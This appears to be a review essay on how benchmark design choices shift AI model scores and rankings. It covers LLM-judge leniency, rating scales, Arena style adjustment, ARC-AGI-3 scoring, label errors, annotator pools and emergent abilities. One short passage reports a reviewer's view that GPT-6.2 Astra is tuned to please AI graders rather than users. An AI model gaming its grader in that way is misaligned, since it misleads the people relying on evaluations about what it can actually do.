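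The judge's strictness can also depend on whether it checks the criteria separately or together. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues had models check chatbot replies against OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one reply, the chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this reply broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked all 57 rules at once.

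In nearly all such inconsistencies, the judge was more lenient when it had more rules to check, and the inconsistencies became more common as the list of rules grew. Clearer rules and further training helped, but telling the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably help. A benchmark creator who combines all the criteria in one request to save money may therefore also make the test easier.

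### Answers that people vote for

Some benchmarks have no written criteria. On the website Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors type in any request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Hiding the models' names stops a company's reputation from swaying the vote, but the way an answer looks can still influence visitors.

In 2024 the site's researchers published an adjustment for this, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Does Style Matter?* Arena normally gives each model a strength, such as a and b, and assumes that the odds of one beating the other depend on the difference, a − b. The adjustment adds terms for style:

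log odds that A wins = a − b + w₁ × (difference in length) + w₂ × (difference in formatting)

The calculation has separate formatting terms for headings, bold text and lists. It estimates the models' strengths and the weights together from the votes. If voters tend to choose the longer answer regardless of which model wrote it, the weight on length, w₁, becomes positive, and a model that writes at length gets less credit for its wins.

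Length mattered far more than formatting. When Arena adjusted its ranking for both, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked alongside much larger ones, fell below most of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first on difficult requests. Arena made the adjusted ranking its default in 2025.

Adjusting votes for style can't fully separate style from substance. A longer answer may win because it contains something useful that the shorter one leaves out, and the adjustment then takes away credit the model deserved. Whether to adjust at all depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Raw votes are better for finding out which answers people like, since people do like headings and lists.

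Another solution is to report the two qualities separately. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks, has one rating for the quality of the analysis and another for presentation. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the first and worse on the second, according to Artificial Analysis. A single vote would have combined the two, leaving each voter to decide how much presentation should count.

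### Accurate judges with different leanings

Benchmark creators who use an LLM judge must choose the model, its instructions and often a rating scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied all of these. In one experiment, judges saw 600 difficult exam questions, each with the correct answer and an answer by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and decided whether Gemini was right. The 60 judge designs combined 10 models, three sets of instructions and two levels of reasoning effort.

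The judge designs were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate, with an average of 96.5%. Cheaper judges with less reasoning did just as well. The judges differed much more in leniency, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff define as the share of a judge's errors in which it passes a wrong answer instead of failing a right one. Switching the model changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. Replacing the shortest instructions with the longest lowered average leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%.

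These shifts in leniency change scores by only a few points, because leniency describes only the judge's errors. A judge of average accuracy makes 21 errors in 600 verdicts. If its leniency is 81.3%, it passes 17 wrong answers and fails 4 right ones, which raises the measured score by about 2.2 points. If its leniency is 52.4%, the errors almost cancel out, and the score rises by only 0.2 points. At that accuracy, a shift of 56.1 points in leniency would move the score by only about 4 points. This would matter little if one judge graded every system, but two companies using different judges could report noticeably different scores for the same answers.

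The accuracy figures may be too high. For 553 of the 600 questions, at least 90% of the designs agreed, and the researchers took the majority's verdict as correct, so an error that nearly all judges shared would be counted as correct. The researchers settled the other 47 questions by hand. On those, two designs that differed only in the judge model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most lenient judge, with at least 96.6% of its errors in the candidate's favour under every design. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that it may favour answers from Google's models. Every answer came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the experiment doesn't show whether Gemini 3.7 Flash would have been as lenient with another company's model.

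Judges are more sensitive to the design when they have no correct answer to consult. In a second experiment, the same models rated sentences for toxicity and for positive or negative feeling. On a scale from 1 to 7, their ratings differed from those of human annotators by only 0.11 points on average. But a scale from −3 to 3 made them overrate toxicity by an average of 0.31 points (after conversion to the 1–7 scale), and changing only the scale moved one judge's average by 0.93 points. This is probably because zero looks like the natural rating for a neutral sentence, although on this scale it means halfway between the least and most toxic.

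The design of a rating scale can affect the ratings that both people and language models give. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, cite a 1991 experiment in which people used the lower half of a questionnaire scale less often when its ends were −5 and 5 instead of 0 and 10. Jo and colleagues tested five recent language models on 16 scales. Changing a single feature, such as the number of points or the use of negative numbers, moved about 20% of texts into a different category, for example from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic".

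The two studies disagree about whether better instructions help. Jo and colleagues found that adding a rubric did not make judges less sensitive to the scale, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that detailed instructions reduced the problem for toxicity. Their longest instructions explained each point on the scale and gave examples, whereas Jo and colleagues' rubric divided each concept into several aspects. The results may differ because explaining the numbers helps more than explaining the concept.

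### One judge, asked twice

Even an unchanged judge doesn't always give the same verdict. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) studied Arena-Hard, a set of 500 coding and mathematics requests on which an LLM judge replaces Arena's voters. Yorke held fixed both the requests and the answers to them by two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared each pair of answers twice, once in each order, using a setting meant to minimise randomness.

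Yorke ran the default setup three times on the same day. GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of the requests changed outcome (win, loss or tie) between any two runs. Most of the changes cancelled out. Between the first two runs, for example, 56 requests moved in GPT-4.1 mini's favour and 49 moved against it.

A difference of one point can still change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. When scored with Arena-Hard's own method and ranked against its published results for 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini placed 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs. Several models ranked near it were within about two points, so a reader who saw only the second run would have thought it four places better than the other two runs suggested.

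Yorke then changed the instructions. Each row of the table compares a setup with the default one.

| Change | Requests with a different outcome | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| None (default setup run again) | 21.2% | About 1 point |
| Accuracy comes before helpfulness | 26.9% | −0.49 |
| Verdict without any reasoning | 41.6% | −4.09 |

Telling the judge to put accuracy first, a substantive choice about what makes an answer good, changed only slightly more outcomes than a rerun did. The seemingly technical choice to ask for a verdict without reasoning had a much larger effect, mainly because the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. That version also omitted the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause. Its verdicts were the most repeatable, with only 5.6% changing on a rerun.

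A model used as a judge can give consistent verdicts and still be influenced by information it was told to ignore. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) tested three models that return a choice or a score without any explanation. One of them, Perplexity Decider, almost always chose the same joke as the funnier of two when it received the same request again. The researchers then added a note claiming that 80% of readers preferred one joke and 20% the other. Swapping the two percentages changed the model's choice for 40.4% of the pairs, even though the instructions told it to judge only the text.

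The wording of the question had a similar effect on another model, Clef Flash. When the researchers asked it for the better of two summaries, its choice matched people's preference 74.4% of the time. When they asked for the worse one and took the other as its choice, agreement fell by 23.4 points, to little better than chance. A benchmark creator could easily use either question and expect the same result.

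Developers may also train their systems to suit such judges. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but it would explain why a system can rate higher on judged benchmarks than among its users.

### Points for efficiency

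A scoring rule can reward the way a system reaches an answer, even when software can check whether the answer is correct. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal. People could solve all of the games.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs. Under the rule published at launch, the creators compare the system with the second-best first-time human player. For each level, they divide that person's number of actions by the system's, cap the result at 1 and square it. If the person needed 10 actions and the system needed 20, the system scores (10/20)² = 25% for the level. It would score 50% without the square, and 100% if the rule rewarded only finishing the level.

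The creators chose this rule because they regard intelligence as the ability to learn new things efficiently. They did not want to give full credit to a program that tries every possible move, which will eventually finish many games without understanding them. Critics replied that most people would also score below 100% when compared with the second-best player, so the scale makes human performance look more uniform than it is. Squaring also brings the score for slow success close to the score for failure, so a system that finished every level in ten times as many actions as the person would score 1%.

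The result also depends on the setup, the software that connects the model to the game. It can determine, for example, how the model sees the screen and how much it remembers of its earlier moves. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes.

The standard setup tests every model under the same conditions, which makes comparisons easier and prevents a company's engineers from building part of the solution into the software. But the software may suit some models better than others, and customers can use whatever setup works best. The adapted setup therefore better reflects what Astra can do with suitable software, while the standard setup better reflects what it can do without special help.

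Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, ahead of Astra's 70.3%. Astra scored 100% with software adapted to it, so comparing that score with Fable's would be unfair unless Fable could also use software adapted to it.

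## Can these choices change which system comes out ahead?

A design choice reverses the order of two systems only if it changes their scores by different amounts, and that difference is larger than the gap between them. On ARC-AGI-3, a different software setup raised Astra's score above Fable's. But removing 125 doubtful questions from four medical benchmarks barely changed the order of 12 models. When Singh and colleagues re-ranked models using only the culturally sensitive questions in MMLU, most of the models that changed rank moved by one place.

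### Random slips and rival answer keys

Take a test of yes/no questions in which each label in the answer key has a probability e of being wrong, purely by chance. A system with true accuracy a earns a point when it answers correctly and the label is right, which happens on a(1 − e) of the items. It also earns one when its answer and the label are both wrong, on (1 − a)e of them. Together these give

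observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

Because the fraction of wrong labels, e, is the same for every system, the better system still has the higher expected score as long as e is below one half. The expected gap between two systems is their true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. If e is 0.1, systems with true accuracies of 80% and 75% score 74% and 70% on average, so a five-point lead becomes a four-point lead.

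On a small test, slips in the labels can still put the worse system ahead by chance. Suppose two systems give different answers to 15 of 100 questions, and the better one is right on 10 of these. Slips in 10% of the labels would put the worse system ahead about 5% of the time. On a test of 1,000 questions with the same proportions, this would practically never happen.

Choosing between two defensible answer keys can have a larger effect. If the keys differ on a share d of the items, switching from the first to the second lowers a system's score by d if it gave the first key's answer on every contested item, and raises it by d if it gave the second key's answer on all of them. These are the largest possible changes, so the gap between two systems can move by up to 2d.

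In the example below, 50 of 1,000 items are contested, so d is 5%. System A gives the first key's answer on 35 of them and the second key's on the other 15, while system B does the opposite.

| | System A | System B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the other 950 items | 770 | 760 | 10 |
| Correct on contested items, first key | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Correct on contested items, second key | 15 | 35 | −20 |
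| Score with the first key | 80.5% | 77.5% | 3 points |
| Score with the second key | 78.5% | 79.5% | −1 point |

A goes from leading by three points to trailing by one, a shift of four points out of a possible ten. The gap would not have changed if both systems had matched the first key equally often, and the studies of shared mistakes on exam questions found that models do tend to choose the same answers.

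The 2d limit is sometimes small enough to show that a lead is safe. The medical audit found an equally defensible alternative answer for about 1.2% of the questions, so no choice between those answers could reverse a lead of more than 2.4 points. But in the DICES conversations, the safety experts and the majority of annotators disagreed on 34% of the verdicts. The limit there is 68 points, which is larger than any realistic lead, so it can't rule out a reversal.

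### Rankings that outlast scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that researchers should trust a benchmark's ranking more than its scores. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" (also quoted in Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, 2026). Statisticians recommend keeping a test set locked away, but researchers put theirs online and competed on them for years. Hardt thinks this should have failed, but it worked because the models' ranking carried over to new data even though their scores did not.

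His main evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it, but they ranked in mostly the same order. The paper also built an easier version of the new test. On that version, none of the 13 leading models moved more than one place in the ranking when an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses.

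Repeating a benchmark's original procedure keeps most of its creators' choices. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) changed as many of ImageNet's choices as possible. Its dataset matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each, but avoids ImageNet's categories, which include 147 kinds of dog. ImageNet's creators paid people to check the labels. For ImageNot, software chose web images whose captions resembled a category's definition, and nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong.

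Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine well-known designs for image-recognition models, starting with AlexNet from 2012, and trained each from scratch on ImageNot. They fixed in advance how much tuning each model could have, so that they couldn't keep adjusting the models until the expected order appeared. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs finished in the same order. Their improvements relative to AlexNet were also nearly the same. If researchers had spent the 2010s competing on ImageNot, they would probably have favoured the same designs.

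This is strong evidence that large improvements persist when the categories, images and labelling method change. The evidence is weaker for designs with similar scores, because the nine designs were milestones from a decade of research and most were several points apart. Salaudeen and Hardt acknowledge that models of similar ability can have overlapping margins of error. When they blurred, cropped or otherwise altered the test images, the top two designs swapped ranks on both datasets. They also cite earlier work in which rankings did not fully carry over to some smaller, older image collections.

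Freiesleben and Zezulka review several ways of scoring ImageNet and find that the rankings are largely consistent, although finer comparisons, such as the size of the gaps between models, depend more on the scoring rule. The rules are open to argument because about 20% of the images have more than one plausible label. For example, a model given a photograph of a dog in a street might guess two kinds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, but it gets no credit if the key lists some other object in the picture.

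### Why language models are harder to rank

Hardt qualifies his argument when he extends it to language models. The designs in the ImageNet studies all learned from the same images, but companies train language models on different text, which they often keep secret, so one model may have seen material much closer to the test than another. "A worse model may have simply crammed better for the test," he writes. GPT-5.2, for example, solved an almost impossible SWE-bench item after recalling a parameter name from a later version of Django.

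He also points out that people use language models for almost any task, so benchmark creators combine many tests into one suite and have to merge the results. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this to an election in which tasks are the voters and models are the candidates. Some suites average each model's scores. Others use only the order of the models on each task and rank each model by how often it beats the others.

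When wins are counted this way, including a weak model can change which of two stronger models comes first. The table below adapts an example from Zhang and Hardt, with nine tasks. Models are listed from best to worst.

| Number of tasks | Order of A, B and C | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D joins, A beats B on six tasks and C on four, giving it ten wins. B also has ten wins and C has seven, so A and B tie for first. D then loses to B on all nine tasks but beats A on three. B gains nine wins and A gains six, so B now leads A by 19 to 16. D finishes third, and the order of A, B and C on each task has not changed.

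A cleverer way of merging the orders would not remove the problem entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no voting method based only on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and Zhang and Hardt show that the proof applies to benchmarks. With at least three tasks and three models, and no restriction on how each task may order them, a method cannot satisfy all of these:

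- No single task decides the result regardless of the others.
- If every task puts A above B, so does the final ranking.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order those two.

Zhang and Hardt tested how much this matters on 11 suites that rank models by wins, including several from HELM, Stanford's large collection of tests. They kept the top fifth of the models in each suite and used an algorithm to search the rest for additions that would change the order most. In more than half the suites, at least one leading model could move half the length of the list or more. These are deliberately bad cases, since nobody chooses competitors to disrupt a ranking, but the competitors do change whenever companies release new models.

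Averaging scores avoids this problem, because adding a new model doesn't change the other models' averages. But labeling errors can still change which model has the higher average. Random errors preserve the order of models on a single task but shrink the gaps between them, so a task with many such errors has less effect on the average ranking. Suppose A scores 90% and 70% on two yes/no tasks and B scores 80% and 78%, which puts A ahead by 80% to 79% on average. If 20% of the labels in the first task are wrong at random, A's expected score on that task falls to 74% and B's to 68%. B then leads by 73% to 72% on average.

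Some suites do have unevenly distributed errors. In MMLU, for example, the virology answer key has many wrong answers. Zhang and Hardt again looked for the worst case, this time by choosing how many labels to randomise in each task. On OpenLLM, a suite of six varied tests, randomising no more than half the labels in any task could reverse the order of 13% of all pairs among 100 models and move one model about 45 places, though few real answer keys have that many errors.

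Zhang and Hardt found that, across seven suites that average scores, the overall ranking was easier to change when the order of the models varied more from task to task (correlation 0.96). When they split ImageNet at random into 20 parts and treated each part as a task, the overall ranking hardly changed, because the models came in much the same order on every part. Creators who want a suite to cover many abilities therefore have to accept an overall ranking that depends more on technical details.

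### Which tasks go into the suite

Creators' choice of tasks can also change which model comes first. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) examined the scores of 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings.

The choice of tasks had a large effect on the exact order of the leaders, but 49 of the 55 models never won, so the first of these numbers is more reassuring than it may seem. Many of the 55 were variants of one design, the Transformer, that differed in technical details, so close scores were likely.

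Dehghani and colleagues found similar instability elsewhere:

- VTAB tests how well image models adapt to 19 new tasks. Its three groups of tasks, which cover ordinary photographs, specialised images such as medical scans, and the structure of scenes, each had a different winner among 32 models. On average, a single task put about 80% of the pairs of models in the same order as the full suite did.
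- Long Range Arena compares models that process long inputs. Four versions that each left out one task had three different winners among them.
- In a set of Atari games, averaging the scores gave a different ranking from taking the median, because a few games on which programs score far above human players dominate the average.

A choice of tasks can also favour a whole type of model. Dehghani and colleagues observe that most tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involve comparing two pieces of text, which suits Transformers because they can process both pieces together. They suggest that other equally reasonable tasks might have encouraged researchers to develop different designs. This is a guess, and Transformers have since succeeded at far more than comparing texts. All the models in the study are now obsolete, but people who design benchmark suites today still make the same kind of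 choice. In October, moving 5% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index would have been enough to swap its top two models.

### Mistakes that large models had learned

*The Benchmark Lottery* also cites research on wrong labels as evidence that correcting them changes the ranking of models, though the original result is more complicated. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) searched ten widely used test sets for errors. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, five crowdworkers reviewed each one, and the researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. By this standard, an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and almost 6% in ImageNet. A later check by experts suggested that the true figure for ImageNet was closer to 20%.

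Correcting or removing the label errors left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. Northcutt and colleagues then looked only at the mislabeled images for which the crowdworkers had agreed on a better label. On these images, NASNet, a large model, ranked first when scored against the original labels but 29th against the corrected labels. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first.

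Part of this reversal is arithmetic, since a model that repeats a wrong label cannot also give the right one. But the large models repeated the labellers' mistakes more often, which random labelling errors would not explain. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models are better at learning every pattern in their training data, including the labellers' habitual errors. The errors in ImageNet's labels were therefore partly systematic, and they favoured newer and larger models.

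Northcutt and colleagues found too few mislabelled images to change which model came out ahead on the full test. After they set aside images with no clear answer, about 2.9% of the rest had a wrong label. They calculated that if mislabelled images made up 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels, while ResNet-50 would still lead on the original labels.

The selection of images may have influenced the result. The algorithm used ResNet-50's predictions both to flag ImageNet labels and to propose corrections, so the sample consists of images on which that model tended to disagree with the original labels. Models that make similar predictions to ResNet-50 would have an advantage on the corrected labels. This could partly explain why ResNet-50 rose from 20th to second place, but not why ResNet-18 beat it.

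### Experts and crowdworkers as judges

When experts and crowdworkers prefer different answers, there may be no wrong label for researchers to correct. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines how a ranking changes when one group replaces the other. Its main dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison, so both groups saw the same answers.

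Annotators in the same group often disagreed. The two experts gave different verdicts half the time, so any rule for settling split votes would have decided many of the labels. Jha avoided this by using only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. On 23.6% of these, the experts' verdict still differed from the crowdworkers' (counting ties as a verdict), and on 9.2% the groups chose opposite winners.

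Jha found much the same in MT-Bench, where the benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts judged some of the same answers. The two groups gave different verdicts on 30.5% of 246 comparisons without a split vote, including 8.5% on which they chose opposite winners.

Despite this, replacing one group's labels with the other's left the ranking of all six models unchanged in both datasets. The disagreements mostly cancelled out, since a model that lost some comparisons under the new labels won others. In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points.

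Two models swap places if their win rates shift relative to each other by more than the gap between them. Jha estimated that these shifts have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping. The closest pair in MultiPref was 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping, so it was partly luck that the order didn't change.

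Jha then calculated what the same shifts would do to longer leaderboards, assuming the models were evenly spread over the same range of win rates. The last column of the table gives the chance for any one pair of neighbouring models, calculated with Jha's method.

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Probability that at least one model moves | Probability that a given pair of neighbours swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
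| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 | 0.34 |

With 20 models, the ranking will almost certainly change somewhere, but the change may only be a swap between the 14th and 15th. First place is less likely to change. If the gap between the top two is typical of neighbours on a list of 20, the choice of annotator pool has about a one-in-three chance of reversing them.

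These probabilities are rough. Jha also redrew random samples of the MultiPref comparisons, and at least one model changed rank in 28% of them. Jha takes this as support for extending the calculation, because it matches the figure for six evenly spaced models. The match looks like a coincidence, though, because the real models weren't evenly spaced. The closest pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping, which is already above 28%, and applying the calculation to the real gaps gives a probability of about 0.6 that some pair swaps. Jha acknowledges that the calculation assumes independent, bell-shaped shifts and that six models are too few to test this properly.

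The rule for split votes could also matter. Jha tried five ways of choosing the labels, and four of them, including one that used only unanimous votes, left the MultiPref ranking unchanged. The fifth, which settled splits by favouring the first answer, then a tie, then the second answer, changed the rank of four of the six models. Jha included it only as a hypothetical case and attributes the result to annotators preferring the second answer much more often in this dataset.

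Individual labels are less stable than rankings, which matters to anyone who uses labels one at a time. Developers often defend an LLM judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Jha tested three open-weight judges, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on samples of MultiPref. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points. A developer could therefore report a higher agreement rate by comparing the judge with crowdworkers instead of experts.

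This lean is fairly small, and its size depends on how it is measured. The three figures come only from comparisons where the judge's verdict stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. Over the full samples, Jha's planned main measure, the differences were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and for two of the judges the margin of error included zero. An earlier run of one judge on half as many comparisons was also inconclusive. Jha had expected the more consistent judges to show a stronger lean, but they showed a weaker one. The judges may have picked up the preference in training, since companies often collect preference data from crowdworkers, but Jha could not test this.

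The order of the answers affected the judges far more than the choice between experts and crowdworkers did. When Jha swapped the two answers, the judges reversed their verdicts on 23.7% to 44.6% of the comparisons.

### Rankings by age, politics and language

Experts and crowdworkers differ mainly in what they know. Members of the general public also differ in age, background and language, so a ranking based on everyone's votes may suit few of the people who rely on it. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a leaderboard designed to measure such differences. HUMAINE comes from Prolific, which recruits people for studies and so has a commercial interest in careful sampling.

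The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns, and then picked a winner overall and on four specific qualities. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the influence of age from ethnicity and politics, and to weight the results to match census data.

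Age affected the rankings most. Among 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. In the United States, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among people aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

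Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models, and it also led on each of the four specific qualities. Petrova and colleagues could not reliably separate many of the lower-ranked models. Some of the movement between groups is therefore probably due to chance, since a small change in votes can move a model several places when scores are close.

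The rankings also depended on which quality participants judged. Grok 3 ranked second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. When asked about trust, ethics and safety, participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. A few ordinary conversations may give people little basis for judging whether a model is safe.

Language may divide voters even more. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages and ranked the models separately for each language family. The top five models overall each moved by an average of 5 to 14 places. One of them, Grok 4, came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

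Moondra and colleagues conclude that the global ranking is largely misleading, but some of their evidence is weaker than it sounds. They stress that most votes cancel out, meaning that each vote for one model is matched by a vote for its rival, but this happens even when voters have a clear favourite. If 60 of 100 people prefer model A and 40 prefer model B, 80 of the votes cancel. Small samples also weaken the evidence, since a few hundred votes are not enough to rank 52 models reliably. However, votes grouped by language separated the models much more sharply than votes grouped at random, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

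They also note that in May 2026, only 50 points separated first place from 50th on Arena's leaderboard, which uses the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. Under the usual Elo formula, the top model would win about 57% of its votes against the model in 50th place. With enough votes, Arena can still establish which of the two models people prefer on average, but a user who picked the lower-ranked one would often be just as happy. When the overall preference is this small, different groups may prefer different models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) measured how often two groups of Arena voters favoured opposite models in the same pair, and also found substantial differences between groups.

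### Leads that are large enough

On a test with an answer key, the smallest share of contested questions that could erase a model's lead is half the size of that lead. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 led Claude Opus 5.5 by 14 points in accuracy. Choosing different defensible answers for the key could close this gap only if at least 7% of the questions were contested. If exactly 7% were, the two models would need to have taken opposite sides on every one of them. The benchmark's creators filtered the questions for ambiguity, so a different key probably wouldn't erase Fable's lead in accuracy.

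A one-point lead has no such protection, and things other than the answer key could also reverse it. One model moved four places between runs of Yorke's judge with identical settings. For votes on open-ended answers, Jha's figure of 4.3 points is a reasonable first guess at the lead needed to survive a switch between experts and crowdworkers. The figure comes from six models and does not cover differences between age groups or languages, which may be larger.

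If system A beats system B on every task in a suite, A stays ahead however the tasks are weighted in the average. Adding another model can't reverse their order in a count of wins either, because on each task A also beats every model that B beats. Random errors don't change this, except by chance on small tests. If A wins on some tasks and B on others, the overall order depends on the weights, and a reader who needs only one of the abilities is better served by the scores for that task.

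The weight given to different groups of voters can also change which system comes out ahead. In the population as a whole, Gemini 2.5 Pro led on all of HUMAINE's qualities, so it would stay first however a reader weighted them. But a company choosing a chatbot for young Americans would have had good reason to pick Magistral.

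## Can these choices change how fast AI appears to improve?

A benchmark can rank AI systems correctly and still give a misleading picture of progress, because the size of the differences between their scores depends on the test. An easy test may hide recent gains because newer models all score near the maximum, and a very hard one may hide earlier gains because older models all scored near zero.

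### Wrong labels near the top of the scale

Suppose one item in ten has a wrong answer in its key, and no system gives that answer. Even a perfect system then scores only 90%. The table covers one model per year, with errors on the other items halving each year.

| Year | Errors on sound items | Errors the benchmark records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 3 | 5% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 12.25% |

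In the last year, the true error rate halves again, but the recorded rate falls by only about 16%, so progress seems to be slowing. A similar effect probably contributed to the slowdown on SWE-bench Verified, where at least 16% of the items had serious flaws.

A system can get past this kind of ceiling by learning the annotators' habits, but then the benchmark overstates progress instead. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, found that this had happened in image recognition. ImageNet's answer key lists only one object per image, even for a photograph of a desk with a computer, monitor and keyboard.

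The researchers relabelled the 50,000 images that people used to compare models. They kept the old label wherever six models all predicted it, which left 24,889 images to check. Five crowdworkers reviewed each of these images, choosing which of the original and model-proposed labels described objects that were present. The new answer key has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and a model's top prediction counts as correct if it matches any accepted label for the image. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 images because they had no accepted label.

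Among the weaker half of the models, a one-point gain on the old labels went with a gain of 0.86 points on the new labels, which accepted every reasonable answer. Among the stronger half, which were mostly more recent, it went with a gain of only 0.51 points, so about half of the recent gain disappeared under the new labels.

The images of desktop computers show where the missing half came from. A model that recognised every object in these images and named one of the correct ones at random would match ImageNet's original labels about 30% of the time. Two of the leading models matched them 71.1% of the time, so they had evidently learned which object the labels tended to name when there were several.

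The new key has its own biases, since models suggested most of the candidate labels. But the best models did slightly better on it, with an error rate of about 9%, compared with 11% on the old key. The old key exaggerated how fast the newest models were improving, while slightly understating how good they were.

### All-or-nothing scoring

The way a benchmark awards points can also make steady improvement look like a sudden leap. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) drew attention to tasks on which small language models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well. If abilities really appear like this, tests on today's models are of little use for predicting what the next ones will do.

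Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that accuracy jumps while the probability the model assigns to each correct word or symbol rises smoothly. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right with probability p, independently of the others, and the benchmark gives credit only when all ten are right, the model's expected score is p¹⁰.

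| Accuracy per step | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 50% to 70% adds less than three points to the score, while raising it from 80% to 99% adds almost 80. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that the jump looks even sharper when researchers have tested only a few model sizes, because there are no results for the sizes in between.

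This explains some jumps but not all. The 2022 paper had already rescored three tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jump remained under every measure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, lists other tasks on which the jump remains when the metric changes, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English.

Smooth measures can mislead too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth (lower is better). If the right answers are evenly spread, a model that puts all its confidence in option A on every four-option question scores 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% scores half that, 0.75, even though neither model does better than chance at answering the questions.

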